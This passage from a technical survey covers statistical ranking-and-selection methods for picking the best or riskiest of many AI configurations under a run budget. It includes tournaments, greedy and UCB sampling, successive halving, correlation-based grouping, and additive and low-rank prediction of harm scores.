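OSSA works with any valid confidence region, so the scores need not be normal. Exact binomial intervals therefore work for a yes-or-no harm score without batching, but they are wide when the list is long. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 12,000 AI configurations 50 times, and one of them does no harm in any run. With a 95% set-wise guarantee, the upper limit on its harm rate is still about 0.23, compared with about 0.07 if it were the only configuration tested. FOSSA would eliminate it only if another configuration's lower limit were above 0.23.

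## Selecting within a fixed number of runs

In most of the procedures so far, the user chooses α and δ, and these determine the number of runs. An evaluator who can run each AI configuration only 50 times has to start from the number of runs instead. A fixed-budget procedure takes a total of B runs as given and makes the best selection it can within that total. Its error rate depends on the true means and variances, which the user does not know, so the selection usually comes without a stated level of confidence.

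The simplest method gives every candidate the same number of runs and picks the one with the highest sample mean. Suppose the best candidate has a true mean of 0.1, all the others have a mean of 0, every standard deviation is 0.5, and the budget allows 100 runs per candidate. Equal allocation finds the best of 4 candidates with probability 82%, but the best of 4,096 with probability 6%, because the largest overestimate grows with the number of rivals. Li and colleagues used this problem to compare greedy sampling with OCBA, and it is also convenient for comparing the other methods.

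### Dividing the budget among tournament rounds

The fixed-budget knockout tournament pairs candidates at random, as the fixed-precision tournament does, and uses new runs for every match. But a formula sets the number of runs in each match in advance, so a match can end before the evidence is clear. The candidate with the higher mean wins.

Hong, Jiang and Zhong, in *Online Supplement of the Paper “Solving Large-Scale Fixed-Budget Ranking and Selection Problems”*, give round r a total of

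B × r/(φ(φ − 1)) × ((φ − 1)/φ)ʳ

runs, where φ is a constant of at least 2. The shares of all possible rounds add up to exactly 1, so the tournament never exceeds its budget. With φ = 2, 1,024 candidates and 100 runs per candidate, the division looks like this:

| Round | Candidates left | Share of the budget | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 25% | 25 |
| 2 | 512 | 25% | 50 |
| 3 | 256 | 19% | 75 |
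| 4 | 128 | 12.5% | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5% | 250 |

Each round costs less than the one before it from round 3 on, yet each survivor gets more runs. This is what keeps the budget linear in k. Let n₁ be the number of runs of each candidate in round 1, so that round r has r × n₁. If the best candidate leads every rival by at least δ, and the difference between one run of each has a variance of at most v, the best candidate loses in round r with probability at most e^(−rρ), where ρ = n₁δ²/(2v). Its chance of winning every match is therefore at least

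(1 − e^(−ρ)) × (1 − e^(−2ρ)) × (1 − e^(−3ρ)) × …,

and this product never falls below e^(−π²/(6ρ)), however many rounds there are. A longer list adds rounds, but the added rounds are the safest ones. The tournament therefore needs a budget only of order k, as *Solving Large-Scale Fixed-Budget Ranking and Selection Problems* proves, instead of k log k.

In the yardstick problem, the best candidate wins its first match with probability 76%, its second with 84% and its tenth with 99%. Multiplying the chances for all rounds gives a probability of correct selection of 44% for 1,024 candidates and 43% for 4,096, and it stays near 42% for any longer list. The general bound establishes the growth rate, but it guarantees a probability of only about 0.1%, which is too low to help in planning a budget.

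For good selection, Hong and colleagues divide δ among the rounds, as in the fixed-precision tournament. With φ = 3, the first round may lose 13% of δ, and the allowance shrinks by 13% each round. Smaller allowances need more runs, so φ must now be at least 3 to make the number of runs per survivor grow fast enough. The lower bound on the probability of good selection is even looser. Raising it to 95% with δ = 0.1 in the yardstick problem would take about 6.4 million runs per candidate.

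The version for m workers starts with a few runs of every candidate and then gives each worker an equal part of the list. Each worker completes its own bracket, gives the local winner a further set number of runs, and reports it to the master, which picks the finalist with the highest mean. The workers hardly need to communicate, but under a fixed budget extra workers can reduce accuracy. With φ = 2, 1,024 candidates and 16 workers, each of the 16 finalists gets 350 runs in the last round, and the probability of correct selection in the yardstick problem is about 45%, ignoring the initial runs. With 256 workers, the tournament is close to equal allocation: each of the 256 finalists gets 150 runs, and the probability falls to about 23%.

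### Always running the current leader

Greedy sampling reaches the same growth rate without a bracket. It runs every candidate once, then always gives the next run to the candidate with the highest average so far. When the runs are used up, it picks the candidate with the highest average.

Greedy sampling works on long lists even though it gives no further runs to candidates that start badly. To see why, suppose first that the best candidate's mean, μ₁, is known exactly. A weaker candidate then receives runs only until its average drops below μ₁, because from then on the best candidate ranks above it. The procedure is therefore certain to select the best candidate if the budget covers the runs that all the weaker candidates need to fall below μ₁.

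Those numbers are random, but they are independent of each other, and by the law of large numbers their total is close to k times their average. For a candidate whose mean is γ below μ₁ and whose standard deviation is σ, the average is C(γ/σ), where

C(x) = exp( Σ Φ(−x√n)/n ), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

In the yardstick problem, γ/σ is 0.2, and C(0.2) is about 4. A few candidates have long lucky streaks and use hundreds of runs, but most drop out after one or two.

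In practice the best candidate's average is also noisy, so Li and colleagues replace μ₁ with the lowest value this average reaches. If that value is γ₀ below μ₁, with γ₀ < γ, a weaker candidate takes C((γ − γ₀)/σ) runs on average to fall below it. A budget proportional to k covers the total number of runs. The probability that the best candidate's average never falls more than γ₀ below μ₁ is 1/C(γ₀/σ), which does not depend on the number of candidates.

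Traditional proofs require the best candidate to win k − 1 comparisons and allow for an error in each one. Here the comparisons affect the result only through the total number of runs they use, which is almost predictable when the list is long. In the slippage configuration with equal variances, the formula gives the exact limiting probability of correct selection, whereas most proofs in this field give only a lower bound.

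### Why more runs do not rescue greedy sampling

The same formula shows the weakness of greedy sampling. In the yardstick problem on a very long list, its probability of finding the best candidate is 17% with a budget of 10 runs per candidate, 24.4% with 100 and 25.1% with 1,000. No budget raises it above 1/C(0.2), or 25.2%.

The best candidate's first run has a 42% chance of falling below 0, the true mean of its rivals. When it does, each rival has some chance of keeping its average above that result forever, and among thousands of rivals a few will. Greedy sampling keeps running those rivals and never runs the best candidate again. It also abandons the best candidate in this way if that candidate's average starts high but later falls below 0.

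Li and colleagues fix this with explore-first greedy, which runs every candidate n₀ times before the greedy phase. As n₀ grows, the best candidate's sample mean becomes very unlikely to fall below the rivals' mean later, so a large enough budget per candidate brings the probability of correct selection as close to 1 as the user wants.

Surprisingly, the greedy phase can be short. It needs at most

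e^(−κn₀) / (1 − e^(−κ)) runs per candidate on average, where κ = (γ − γ₀)²/(2σ²).

With γ₀ = 0.05 in the yardstick problem, this comes to 16 runs per candidate after 500 exploratory runs, 1.4 after 1,000 and less than 0.01 after 2,000. Equal allocation alone fails on long lists because a few rivals out of thousands get averages that are too high. A greedy phase retests exactly those few and needs few extra runs to show that they are not the best.

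In tests with 8,192 candidates, a lead of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the success rate of plain greedy sampling stayed near the formula's limit of 13% as the budget rose from 100 to 800 runs per candidate. The success rate of explore-first greedy rose to more than 90%. With 200 runs per candidate, any exploration share between 50% and 80% gave nearly the same result, but a share of 100% gave one of the worst.

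When the true means were spread out, only about 2% of the weaker candidates received any runs in the greedy phase. The waste is therefore in the exploration phase, which gives weak candidates as many runs as promising ones. An enhanced version first spends some of the budget on a rough ranking, then divides the candidates into groups, each twice as large as the one ranked above it, and gives every group the same total number of exploratory runs. With four groups and an average of 40 exploratory runs per candidate, each candidate in the top group gets 150 and each one in the bottom group gets 18.

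The greedy phase is hard to spread over many workers, because the result of each run determines where the next one goes. Li and colleagues therefore give the leader a batch of runs at a time and split the batch among the workers. Batches of 200 hardly changed the accuracy, but the time saved shrank as they added workers, because all the workers wait for the slowest run in each batch.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

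Another fix is to rank candidates by an upper confidence bound (UCB), which is a candidate's average plus a bonus that shrinks as it gets more runs. A candidate whose first run goes badly still has a large bonus, so it gets another run without a separate exploration phase.

Li, Fan and Hong (2025), in *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*, study rules that score each candidate by its average plus a bonus, which depends only on the candidate's own number of runs and shrinks towards zero. The rules finally select the candidate with the most runs, not the one with the highest average. As in the argument for greedy sampling, a weaker candidate receives runs only until its score falls below the lowest score that the best candidate ever reaches, and the total number of runs grows in proportion to k. A larger bonus keeps the best candidate's score higher, but weaker candidates take longer to drop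 out.

This proof requires only that the variances stay below some common limit, so it covers many non-normal scores, including many with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Such scores cause more trouble on long lists, because a few extreme results are almost certain among thousands of candidates. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods designed for normal data worked adequately with heavy tails on lists of fewer than 20 candidates but lost much of their accuracy at around 500. Averages of many runs are nearly normal, which is the usual justification for using these methods on other data, but this justification fails when the budget allows only a limited number of runs per candidate.

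A harm score between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy tails, so the extension matters more to an AI evaluator when scores are unbounded, such as the money an agent loses in a simulated market.

The same paper relaxes the requirement of a fixed lead. In one family of problems, rivals get closer to the best candidate as the list grows. If the gaps shrink slowly enough, a UCB rule still finds the best candidate with a budget proportional to k.

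In UCB1, the best-known rule, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where n is the candidate's own number of runs and t is the total over all candidates, so a candidate's bonus rises while it is not being run and others are. After 1.2 million runs over 12,000 configurations, the bonus is 0.53 for a configuration with 100 runs and 0.75 for one with 50. UCB1 would then select the second over the first even if its harm score were 0.2 lower. In the tests, UCB1 spread its runs too evenly and did significantly worse than the rules with simpler bonuses. The paper does not recommend a particular simpler bonus, as its aim is theoretical.

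### Halving the field

Successive halving, which comes from research on best-arm identification, is older than these methods and nearly as simple. Each round gives all survivors the same number of new runs, ranks them by their means and drops the lower half. The original version divides the budget equally among the rounds. With 1,024 candidates and 102,400 runs, there are ten rounds of 10,240 runs. Every candidate gets 10 runs in the first round, and the two candidates left in the last round get 5,120 each.

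The best candidate only has to finish in the upper half of each round, rather than beat one particular rival. In the yardstick problem with 1,024 candidates, counting only each round's new runs, its chance of winning is about 51%, compared with 44% in the tournament. This advantage fades on much longer lists because the budget is split among more rounds. With a million candidates and the same 100 runs per candidate, the first round can use only five of them. Nobody has proved linear growth for this version. A modified version has such a proof, but it needs at least 81 runs per candidate.

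Li and colleagues compared successive halving with the fixed-budget tournament and explore-first greedy on the production-line problem, using four lists of designs. The table covers the shortest and longest lists. A selection is good if the chosen design's throughput is within 0.01 of the best. Six designs on the shortest list and four on the longest meet this criterion.

| Procedure | Correct, 3,249 designs, 100 runs each | Correct, 41,624 designs, 100 runs each | Good, 41,624 designs, 30 runs each | Good, 41,624 designs, 100 runs each |
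|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 40% | 40% | 64% | 71% |
| Tournament with seeding | 46% | 47% | 70% | 80% |
| Explore-first greedy | 38% | 30% | 48% | 58% |
| Enhanced explore-first greedy | 59% | 63% | 78% | 92% |
| Successive halving | 63% | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| Successive halving, modified | 61% | 65% | budget too small | 97% |

The numbers of runs are averages over the list. Original successive halving had the highest rate of correct selection on all four lists, although it is the only method in the table without a proof of linear growth. A growth rate describes behavior as the list becomes infinitely long, and 41,624 designs are evidently too few for it to determine the methods' ranking. The ranking also depends on the problem, and the enhanced greedy method came first in other tests by the same team.

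Rough early rankings helped both families, even after accounting for the runs used to produce them. The tournament used the rankings to seed its bracket, and the greedy method used them to concentrate its exploration.

### Promoting candidates without waiting

Successive halving cannot drop the lower half of the candidates in a round until all of them have finished. Suppose 1,000 workers test 12,000 AI configurations over 14 rounds. If most runs take ten minutes but a few in each round take an hour, waiting for the slow runs could add as much as 12 hours in total.

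Engineers who tune machine-learning models use an asynchronous version to avoid this. It replaces rounds with levels, each with a set number of runs. Whenever a worker becomes free, the procedure searches from the highest level down for a candidate that is in the top half of the results so far at its level and has not yet moved up. If it finds one, the worker runs that candidate at the next level. Otherwise, the worker starts a new candidate at the lowest level.

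Suppose eight candidates finish the first level in this order, with mean scores of 0.20, 0.15, 0.40, 0.50, 0.10, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.45. Ordinary halving waits for all eight and promotes those with 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The asynchronous version promotes the first candidate, with 0.20, as soon as the second result arrives, because it is the better of the two. It later promotes the same four as ordinary halving, so starting early leads to one unnecessary promotion.

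Wrong promotions become rarer as results accumulate, because the middle of the ranking stabilizes. If arrival order is unrelated to quality, the number of wrong promotions at a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates, which gives on the order of a hundred for 12,000 configurations. A wrong promotion wastes runs but does not eliminate any candidate, and a good candidate that arrives late can still move up.

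However, the order of arrival may well be related to quality. If harmful runs take longer, the most dangerous configurations finish each level last, and the early promotions go to harmless ones. Each configuration's mean is still unbiased as long as the procedure waits for all of that configuration's runs at that level. But under a fixed budget, the harmless configurations may use up the runs before the dangerous ones are ready to move up. An evaluator could reserve part of the budget for each level to prevent this.

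Another difference between tuning and selection limits what carries over. In tuning, a higher level usually means training the same model for longer, so early scores may be misleading because some models learn slowly. In ranking and selection, a higher level means more independent runs, and noise is the only reason early scores are misleading.

### Choosing prompts on a budget

Prompt selection closely fits the fixed-budget setting. Each prompt is a candidate, each scored answer to a test question is a run, and the cost of model calls limits the number of runs. Li and colleagues list prompt engineering among the applications of UCB rules, citing 2023 work by Pryzant and co-authors.

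Suppose a developer has 200 prompts and can pay for 10,000 answers, each scored right or wrong. Equal allocation gives every prompt 50 answers. For a prompt that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 0.07, so some of the 200 scores will almost certainly be far too high. Successive halving would use eight rounds of 1,250 answers. The first round gives each prompt only six answers, which is enough to discard many of the worst prompts, and the last round gives the two finalists 625 each, with a standard error of 0.02.

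Using the same questions for all the prompts in a round should make the comparison more precise, as shared random inputs do in simulations, but the proofs for greedy and UCB rules assume independent results. Developers should retest the chosen prompt on new questions before reporting how well it works, because a winner's score tends to be a little too high.

### Letting costs decide when to stop

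Procedures that take a fixed budget or a guarantee level such as 95% as given don't explain how to choose that number. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, propose setting neither in advance. Their procedures minimise the sum of the cost of the runs and the expected loss from selecting a candidate that is worse than the best.

The simplest case compares one candidate with a known standard. Let θ be the unknown difference between them, measured in money, let σ be the standard deviation of a run, and let each run cost c. After n runs, the expected total cost is

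cn + |θ| × Φ(−|θ|√n/σ).

The second term is the size of a mistake times its probability. If the difference is tiny, a mistake hardly matters. If it is huge, a mistake is very unlikely. The loss is greatest in between, at |θ| = 0.75σ/√n, where it equals 0.17σ/√n. Minimising cn + 0.17σ/√n gives

n = (0.085σ/c)^(2/3).

For σ = $100,000 and c = $1, the best number of runs is about 416. If a run cost eight times as much, the best number would be a quarter of that. The formula doesn't use α or δ. In the worst case, the procedure chooses wrongly with probability 23% whatever a run costs, because cheaper runs reduce the size of the worst mistake but not its probability. If the user does set a δ, the error rate falls once runs are cheap enough.

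Stopping early when the evidence is clear saves more. In a version of the same example that starts from a prior distribution for θ, the best fixed number of runs was 207, with an expected total cost of about $419. When the procedure could stop after any run, it used 119 runs on average and the total cost fell to about $190. The number of runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 164.

For longer lists, Chick and colleagues use a two-stage rule of the same form as Rinott's. Candidate i receives g²Sᵢ² runs in total, or the first-stage number if that is larger. The expected loss is then at most ζ/g, where ζ is a constant that depends on the number of candidates and the size of the first stage. If the first stage is small, the best g satisfies approximately

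g³ = ζ / (2 Σ cᵢσᵢ²).

Adding candidates increases the sum on the right and so lowers g. If ζ stayed the same, doubling the list would reduce the runs per candidate by 37%. KN and Rinott's rule instead give each candidate more runs as the list grows. Accepting a less precise choice can be worthwhile on a long list, because extra runs for every candidate improve only one choice.

A sequential version estimates how much one more run of each candidate would lower the expected loss. It runs the candidate with the largest gain net of the run's price and stops when no gain exceeds that price. This rule can stop too early because it evaluates only one more run, which may seem worthless even when fifty would change the decision. In tests with five candidates, it did well when the best candidate was also the least noisy, but when the best was the noisiest, its total cost was higher than the two-stage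 rule's at every price tested. No procedure had the lowest total cost in every test, and the tests covered only two and five candidates, so they are weak evidence about lists of thousands.

To apply the method to risk screening, an evaluator has to put a price on missed harm. Suppose the evaluator compares one configuration with a fixed limit on its harm score, each run costs $5, the standard deviation is 0.4, and an error of 1.0 in the harm score would cost $1 million. The formula gives about 360 runs. If the harm is ten times as costly, it gives about 1,670, so even a rough valuation narrows the choice considerably. But the formula assigns the same cost to approving a configuration above the limit as to rejecting one equally far below it, and few evaluators would agree with that.

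## Using similarities between candidates

The procedures described so far learn about a candidate mainly by running it. This ignores useful information when the candidates are AI configurations, since hundreds of them may share a model and all of them may attempt the same tasks. Such similarities can reduce the number of runs needed. Differences between candidates are easier to measure if their results rise and fall together. If the candidates' true means also follow a pattern, runs of some candidates can help predict the means of others. Prediction can save far more runs, but the procedure may miss the best candidate if the assumed pattern is wrong.

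### Grouping candidates whose results move together

Suppose an evaluator runs two configurations 50 times each, the standard deviation of a run is 0.4, and the true means differ by 0.05. If the results are independent, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of 0.08, and the worse configuration has a 27% chance of having the higher sample mean. If the evaluator runs both configurations on the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error falls to 0.04 and that chance falls to 11%.

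Many parallel procedures give each worker a random part of the list, so a worker compares mostly candidates that have little to do with each other. Zhang and Peng (2024), in *Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection*, put strongly correlated candidates on the same worker instead. Their method, P3C, works as follows:

1. The workers run every candidate a few times, with the same random inputs or test data for the first run of each, the second run of each, and so on. These runs serve only to estimate correlations.
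2. One processor takes a small random sample of the list and puts each candidate in a group of its own. It then repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most strongly correlated pair, until the planned number of groups remains.
3. In each group, it picks as a prototype the candidate that follows the group's common ups and downs most closely.
4. The workers assign every other candidate to the group whose prototype it correlates with most. If that group is full, the candidate goes to the next closest.
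5. Each worker selects the best candidate in its group with new runs, using KN or a knockout tournament, for example. If too many winners remain for one processor, the grouping and selection start again. Otherwise, a final comparison picks the best.

The sampling in step 2 avoids estimating the correlation between every pair of candidates, which would mean about 5 billion pairs for 100,000 candidates. The sample only has to include some candidates from every group. With eight groups of equal size, a random sample of 50 has about a 99% chance of doing so.

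Zhang and Peng calculated the effect of correlation for five candidates with true means of 2.1, 2.0, 1.95, 1.9 and 1.9, the same variance and 10 runs each. When the correlation between the best candidate and each of the others rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability that the best had the highest sample mean rose from 67% to 75%. The probability that one of the two worst candidates had the highest sample mean fell from 3.5% to 2.0%. Correlation among the other candidates also slightly raised the best candidate's probability, probably because when their sample means rise together, there are fewer separate chances for one to exceed the best candidate's.

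### How much grouping saved

Zhang and Peng first tested P3C on a simulated search for painkillers, with up to about 87,000 candidate drugs, δ = 0.1, a 90% PCS target and 20 initial runs per drug. Including the initial runs, P3C needed on average 46% as many runs as random grouping when used with KN, and 68% as many when used with the knockout tournament. The versions with random groups also shared random inputs, so the saving came from the grouping alone.

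With 65,536 drugs, grouping took about 12 seconds and cut KN's total time from 168 to 89 seconds, but with 2,048 drugs it raised KN's time from 3.7 to 8.1 seconds. The test also suits the method unusually well, because the simulation attaches noise to chemical building blocks, and drugs that share a block share its noise.

The second test was a neural architecture search, which looks for the best layout of a neural network. Zhang and Peng generated 100,000 layouts for a network that classifies small images. Each run tested a network on 32 images, so the 10,000 test images allowed about 312 runs per network. The total budget ranged from 10 million to 30 million runs, and Zhang and Peng repeated the selection 1,000 times.

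With random groups, the fixed-budget tournament had less than a 5% chance of finding the best network. OCBA and a version of it that accounts for correlation did even worse. Grouping by correlation took about 10 seconds and raised the success rates of both OCBA methods more than tenfold, to above the tournament's.

The low rates are partly due to a strict test, which counted a choice just 0.01 percentage points below the best as wrong. Accuracy on 10,000 images can take only 10,001 values, so many of the 100,000 networks must tie with others. Good selection would have been a more useful measure. The largest budget was also close to the 31 million runs needed to test every network on every image, which would identify the best network with certainty because the test defined "best" as the highest accuracy on those images. The savings are therefore more relevant at the smaller budgets.

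### What a poor grouping costs

Zhang and Peng prove that grouping helps if it is better than random. Their theorem covers a simplified case with k groups of equal size, each with one clearly best candidate, and a fixed number of runs for every candidate. Let Q be the average share of a local best's opponents that truly belong in its group. The guaranteed gain in the probability of selecting the local best is then proportional to

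Q − 1/k,

where 1/k is the share that random assignment would give. With 104 groups, as in the drug test, random assignment gives about 1%. A grouping with Q = 10% would still secure about 9% of the gain guaranteed for a perfect one.

If the grouping is no better than random, the user has wasted the initial runs, which would total 240,000 for 12,000 AI configurations with 20 runs each. Correlations estimated from 20 runs are also rough, with a standard error of about 0.2 when the true correlation is zero. An evaluator could instead group configurations by model, which takes no runs, but configurations with the same model may not have strongly correlated results.

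P3C with KN keeps its PCS guarantee even if the grouping is bad, because KN allows for correlated candidates, the groups depend only on separate runs, and the error allowances for all rounds add up to α. The total number of runs still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, as long as group size has a fixed limit. But like the basic knockout tournament, P3C does not guarantee PGS, because small losses can add up over the rounds.

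Grouping can also make risk screening worse. If the five most dangerous configurations share a model, they may well end up on one worker, which keeps only one of them.

### Adding up the effects of model, prompt and scaffold

The drugs in the simulated search had more structure than P3C used. Each drug's value was the sum of the values of six building blocks, chosen from 44 in all. An additive model with 39 free parameters would therefore describe the true means of all 87,000 drugs.

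An evaluator could assume the same structure for AI configurations:

mean harm score = baseline + model effect + prompt effect + scaffold effect.

With 10 models, 30 prompts and 8 scaffolds, this model has one baseline, 9 differences between models, 29 between prompts and 7 between scaffolds. That makes 46 free parameters for 2,400 combinations.

Using the model can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the standard deviation of a run is 0.4 and the evaluator runs each combination once. If the model is right, each predicted mean has a standard error of 0.4 × √(46/2,400), or about 0.055. Reaching the same precision without the model would take about 52 runs of each combination, or 125,000 in total.

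Additivity also makes selection much easier, because the riskiest combination then consists of the riskiest model, prompt and scaffold. The evaluator can therefore solve three small selection problems with 48 candidates in total. Giving each problem an error rate of α/3 preserves the PCS guarantee, and dividing δ by three as well preserves the PGS guarantee. However, both guarantees then depend on the additive model being correct.

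### One dangerous combination

The additive model fails when factors interact, for example when a prompt is dangerous with only one model. In the table below, prompt 4 is fairly harmless with models X and Y but very dangerous with Z. Each cell gives the true harm score, followed in brackets by the best additive fit, assuming unlimited data.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
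| X | 0.30 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.40 (0.35) | 0.30 (0.45) |
| Y | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.10 (0.25) |
| Z | 0.05 (0.15) | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.25) | 0.65 (0.35) |

The additive model picks X with prompt 4, whose true score is only 0.30. It spreads the danger of Z with prompt 4 over the whole row and column, so it predicts 0.35 for that pair instead of 0.65.

In a larger table, the fitted scores barely reflect the exception. Suppose that, in the design with 2,400 combinations, pairing one model with one prompt adds 0.60 to the harm score. The fitted score for that pair rises by only 0.08 if this happens with all eight scaffolds, and by about 0.01 if it happens with just one. More runs do not reduce this error, because it comes from the form of the fitted model rather than from noise.

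The evaluator can add interactions between every pair of factors, which raises the number of parameters from 46 to 573, still less than a quarter of the 2,400 configurations. Every model must then run with every prompt at least once, and the fit can still miss a danger that appears only when a particular model, prompt and scaffold are combined. Adding three-way interactions removes the saving, because the model then has 2,400 parameters, one for each configuration.

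### Do real configurations behave additively?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, found that an additive model predicts the success of coding agents fairly well. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In their version, the log-odds of success are

model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty.

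A scaffold that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 5% to only 12.5%. The additive structure therefore still allows the same scaffold to change success rates by different amounts.

They tested the model on agents whose language model and scaffold both appeared in the training data, but never together. It predicted individual successes and failures significantly better than each task's average success rate did. This supports using the model for routine prediction, but a model that predicts most results well can still miss one exceptional combination.

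Safety scores can show much stronger interactions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions.

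The additive log-odds model cannot reproduce this pattern, because it predicts that a change of scaffold shifts every language model's results in the same direction. Averages also hide the pattern. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, so an evaluator who saw only this figure might have dropped scaffolds from the design.

Gringras attributes much of the average map-reduce effect to a change in question format, since the scaffold removes the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls. The results therefore do not establish that harmful agent behaviour interacts in the same way. Evaluators can measure such interactions by running every model with every scaffold on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does.

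### Estimating scores from a few answers

Another way to save runs is to test every configuration on a few questions and predict its answers to the rest. The data form a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each question, and most cells are empty.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies an item-response model to prompts. In its method, PromptEval, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the prompt's quality minus the question's difficulty. The model can also use features of the prompt's text, so that answers to one prompt inform the estimates for prompts with similar wording. PromptEval samples prompt-question pairs roughly evenly across prompts and across questions. It then estimates a prompt's score by combining the observed answers with predictions for the questions that prompt wasn't tested on.

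The tests used 100 or more prompt templates per task and 200 to 1,600 answers. On the knowledge test MMLU, 200 answers amount to less than 1% of the table for one subject. That was usually enough to estimate the median score across prompts accurately, but estimating the highest and lowest scores, which matter for risk screening, took more. With 100 prompts, 200 answers average only two per prompt, so the prediction for an unusual prompt relies heavily on results from the other prompts.

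PromptEval also chose better prompts than an earlier method when used to find the best one. Maia Polo and colleagues proved that its estimates converge to the true distribution of scores as the table grows, but only if the item-response model is correct. They also found that different language models did not consistently prefer the same templates, so an evaluator should not expect a prompt to have the same effect on every model.

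Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, combined prediction with adaptive sampling. They extended UCB-E, which always tests the configuration with the highest average plus bonus. The extended version fills the empty cells of the score table by low-rank factorization, which describes each row and each column by a few numbers. In the simplest case, rank 1, each row and each column has one number, and the predicted score is their product. If a table of 205 prompts and 784 questions followed this pattern exactly, 988 answers could determine all 160,720.

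Real tables follow the pattern only roughly, so the procedure first collects 5% of the answers at random. It then fits the factorization 64 times, each time leaving out some of the data, and treats disagreement between the fits as a sign of uncertainty. Next, it tests the configuration with the highest upper estimate on that configuration's most uncertain question.

Zhou and colleagues report finding the best model or prompt with 5–15% of the answers usually needed, although the hardest data set required more than 20% to succeed in every trial. They counted near-ties as correct, so their criterion is closer to good selection. On two hard prompt-selection problems, low-rank prediction reduced the answers needed by about another 10% of the table, but on easier problems plain UCB-E needed slightly fewer answers.

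They state a lower bound on PCS only for plain UCB-E:

1 − 2Tm × exp(−(T − m)/(18H)),

where T is the number of answers, m is the number of configurations, and H is the sum of 1/gap² over all configurations except the best. On all six of their data sets, this bound is below zero even when T covers the whole table and the answer is certain. The good results are therefore empirical.

### Correcting the predictions

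Predicted answers can be wrong in the same direction for a whole row. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) corrects for this with a method called PULSE. At each step, PULSE adds up the observed scores and the predicted scores for the remaining questions. It then tests one of the remaining questions at random and adds the actual score minus the predicted score, multiplied by the number of remaining questions.

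Suppose a configuration faces 100 questions and has done harm on 8 of the first 20. The predictions for the other 80 add up to 40, but the configuration would actually do harm on 24 of them. Accepting the predictions gives a score of (8 + 40)/100 = 0.48, while the true score is (8 + 24)/100 = 0.32. For a question chosen at random from the remaining 80, the actual score minus the prediction is on average 24/80 − 40/80 = −0.2. The average correction for all 80 is therefore 80 × (−0.2) = −16, and the expected estimate is (8 + 40 − 16)/100 = 0.32.

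A single correction is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from many steps. It also gives less weight to predictions that have been unhelpful. With the ideal weight, a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and actual answers roughly halves the variance.

Tolochinsky and colleagues used the results of about 4,400 models, taking the older half to fit the numbers that describe the questions and the newer half as candidates. To reach a 95% success rate over 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer answers than UCB-E. A version that treated predictions as real answers did worst throughout, even worse than using no predictions.

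PULSE has its own lower bound on PCS, which accounts for adaptive testing and changing predictions. But with the budget of 540,800 answers and at least 1,000 models, this bound is also below zero, however large the gaps between the models, so it does not guarantee the observed 95% rate.

The confidence intervals for single models are more useful. If an evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance and knows an upper limit on the variance, one-shot screening can use these intervals with an error rate of α/k for each of k configurations. This gives the set-wise guarantee, though the intervals may be too wide to eliminate many configurations. "Good" here refers to one recorded answer per question. If an agent might behave differently on a second attempt, the evaluator needs repeated runs and an interval that accounts for them.

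### Cheap rankings before costly runs

An evaluator can also start with a quick, unreliable judgement of every candidate and save the long runs for the most promising ones. *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (Wijaya, Lo and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, PRISMS, for choosing which molecules to test in a laboratory.

A lightweight ranker first compares many pairs of molecules and predicts which molecule in each pair is better. PRISMS uses these predictions to estimate a value for each molecule, then sends selected pairs to a more reliable ranker. It prioritises pairs in which each molecule has a nearly equal chance of being better and the difference in value is still poorly known. The outcome of a comparison has about five times as much variance when each molecule has a 50% chance of winning as when one has a 95% chance. The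 laboratory tests the molecules with the highest final estimates, and the results improve the next round.

In simulated searches of up to 1,010 molecules, with 10 laboratory tests per round, PRISMS found half of the ten best molecules in about 42% fewer rounds than a method that only predicted values. Choosing pairs for the better ranker selectively rather than at random reduced the number of rounds by about 15%. The weaker ranker was right about 60% of the time at first and 68% later. The better ranker was simulated, with random errors in 25% of cases. Real rankers may make the same mistake about a whole class of candidates, and more comparisons would not correct it.

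One could screen AI configurations quickly by asking the model written questions without its scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring an agent's behaviour from such answers requires a strong and unsupported assumption, since the scaffold changes the model's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. A ranker based on these answers could miss configurations that become dangerous only with tools.

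If the first pass discards candidates, its errors weaken the overall guarantee. Suppose it keeps 1,200 of 12,000 configurations and has a 10% chance of discarding the riskiest. If the second stage has 95% PCS, the overall guarantee is 85%, and PGS falls in the same way if the discarded configuration was the only good one. If the ranker's miss rate is unknown, there is no overall guarantee.

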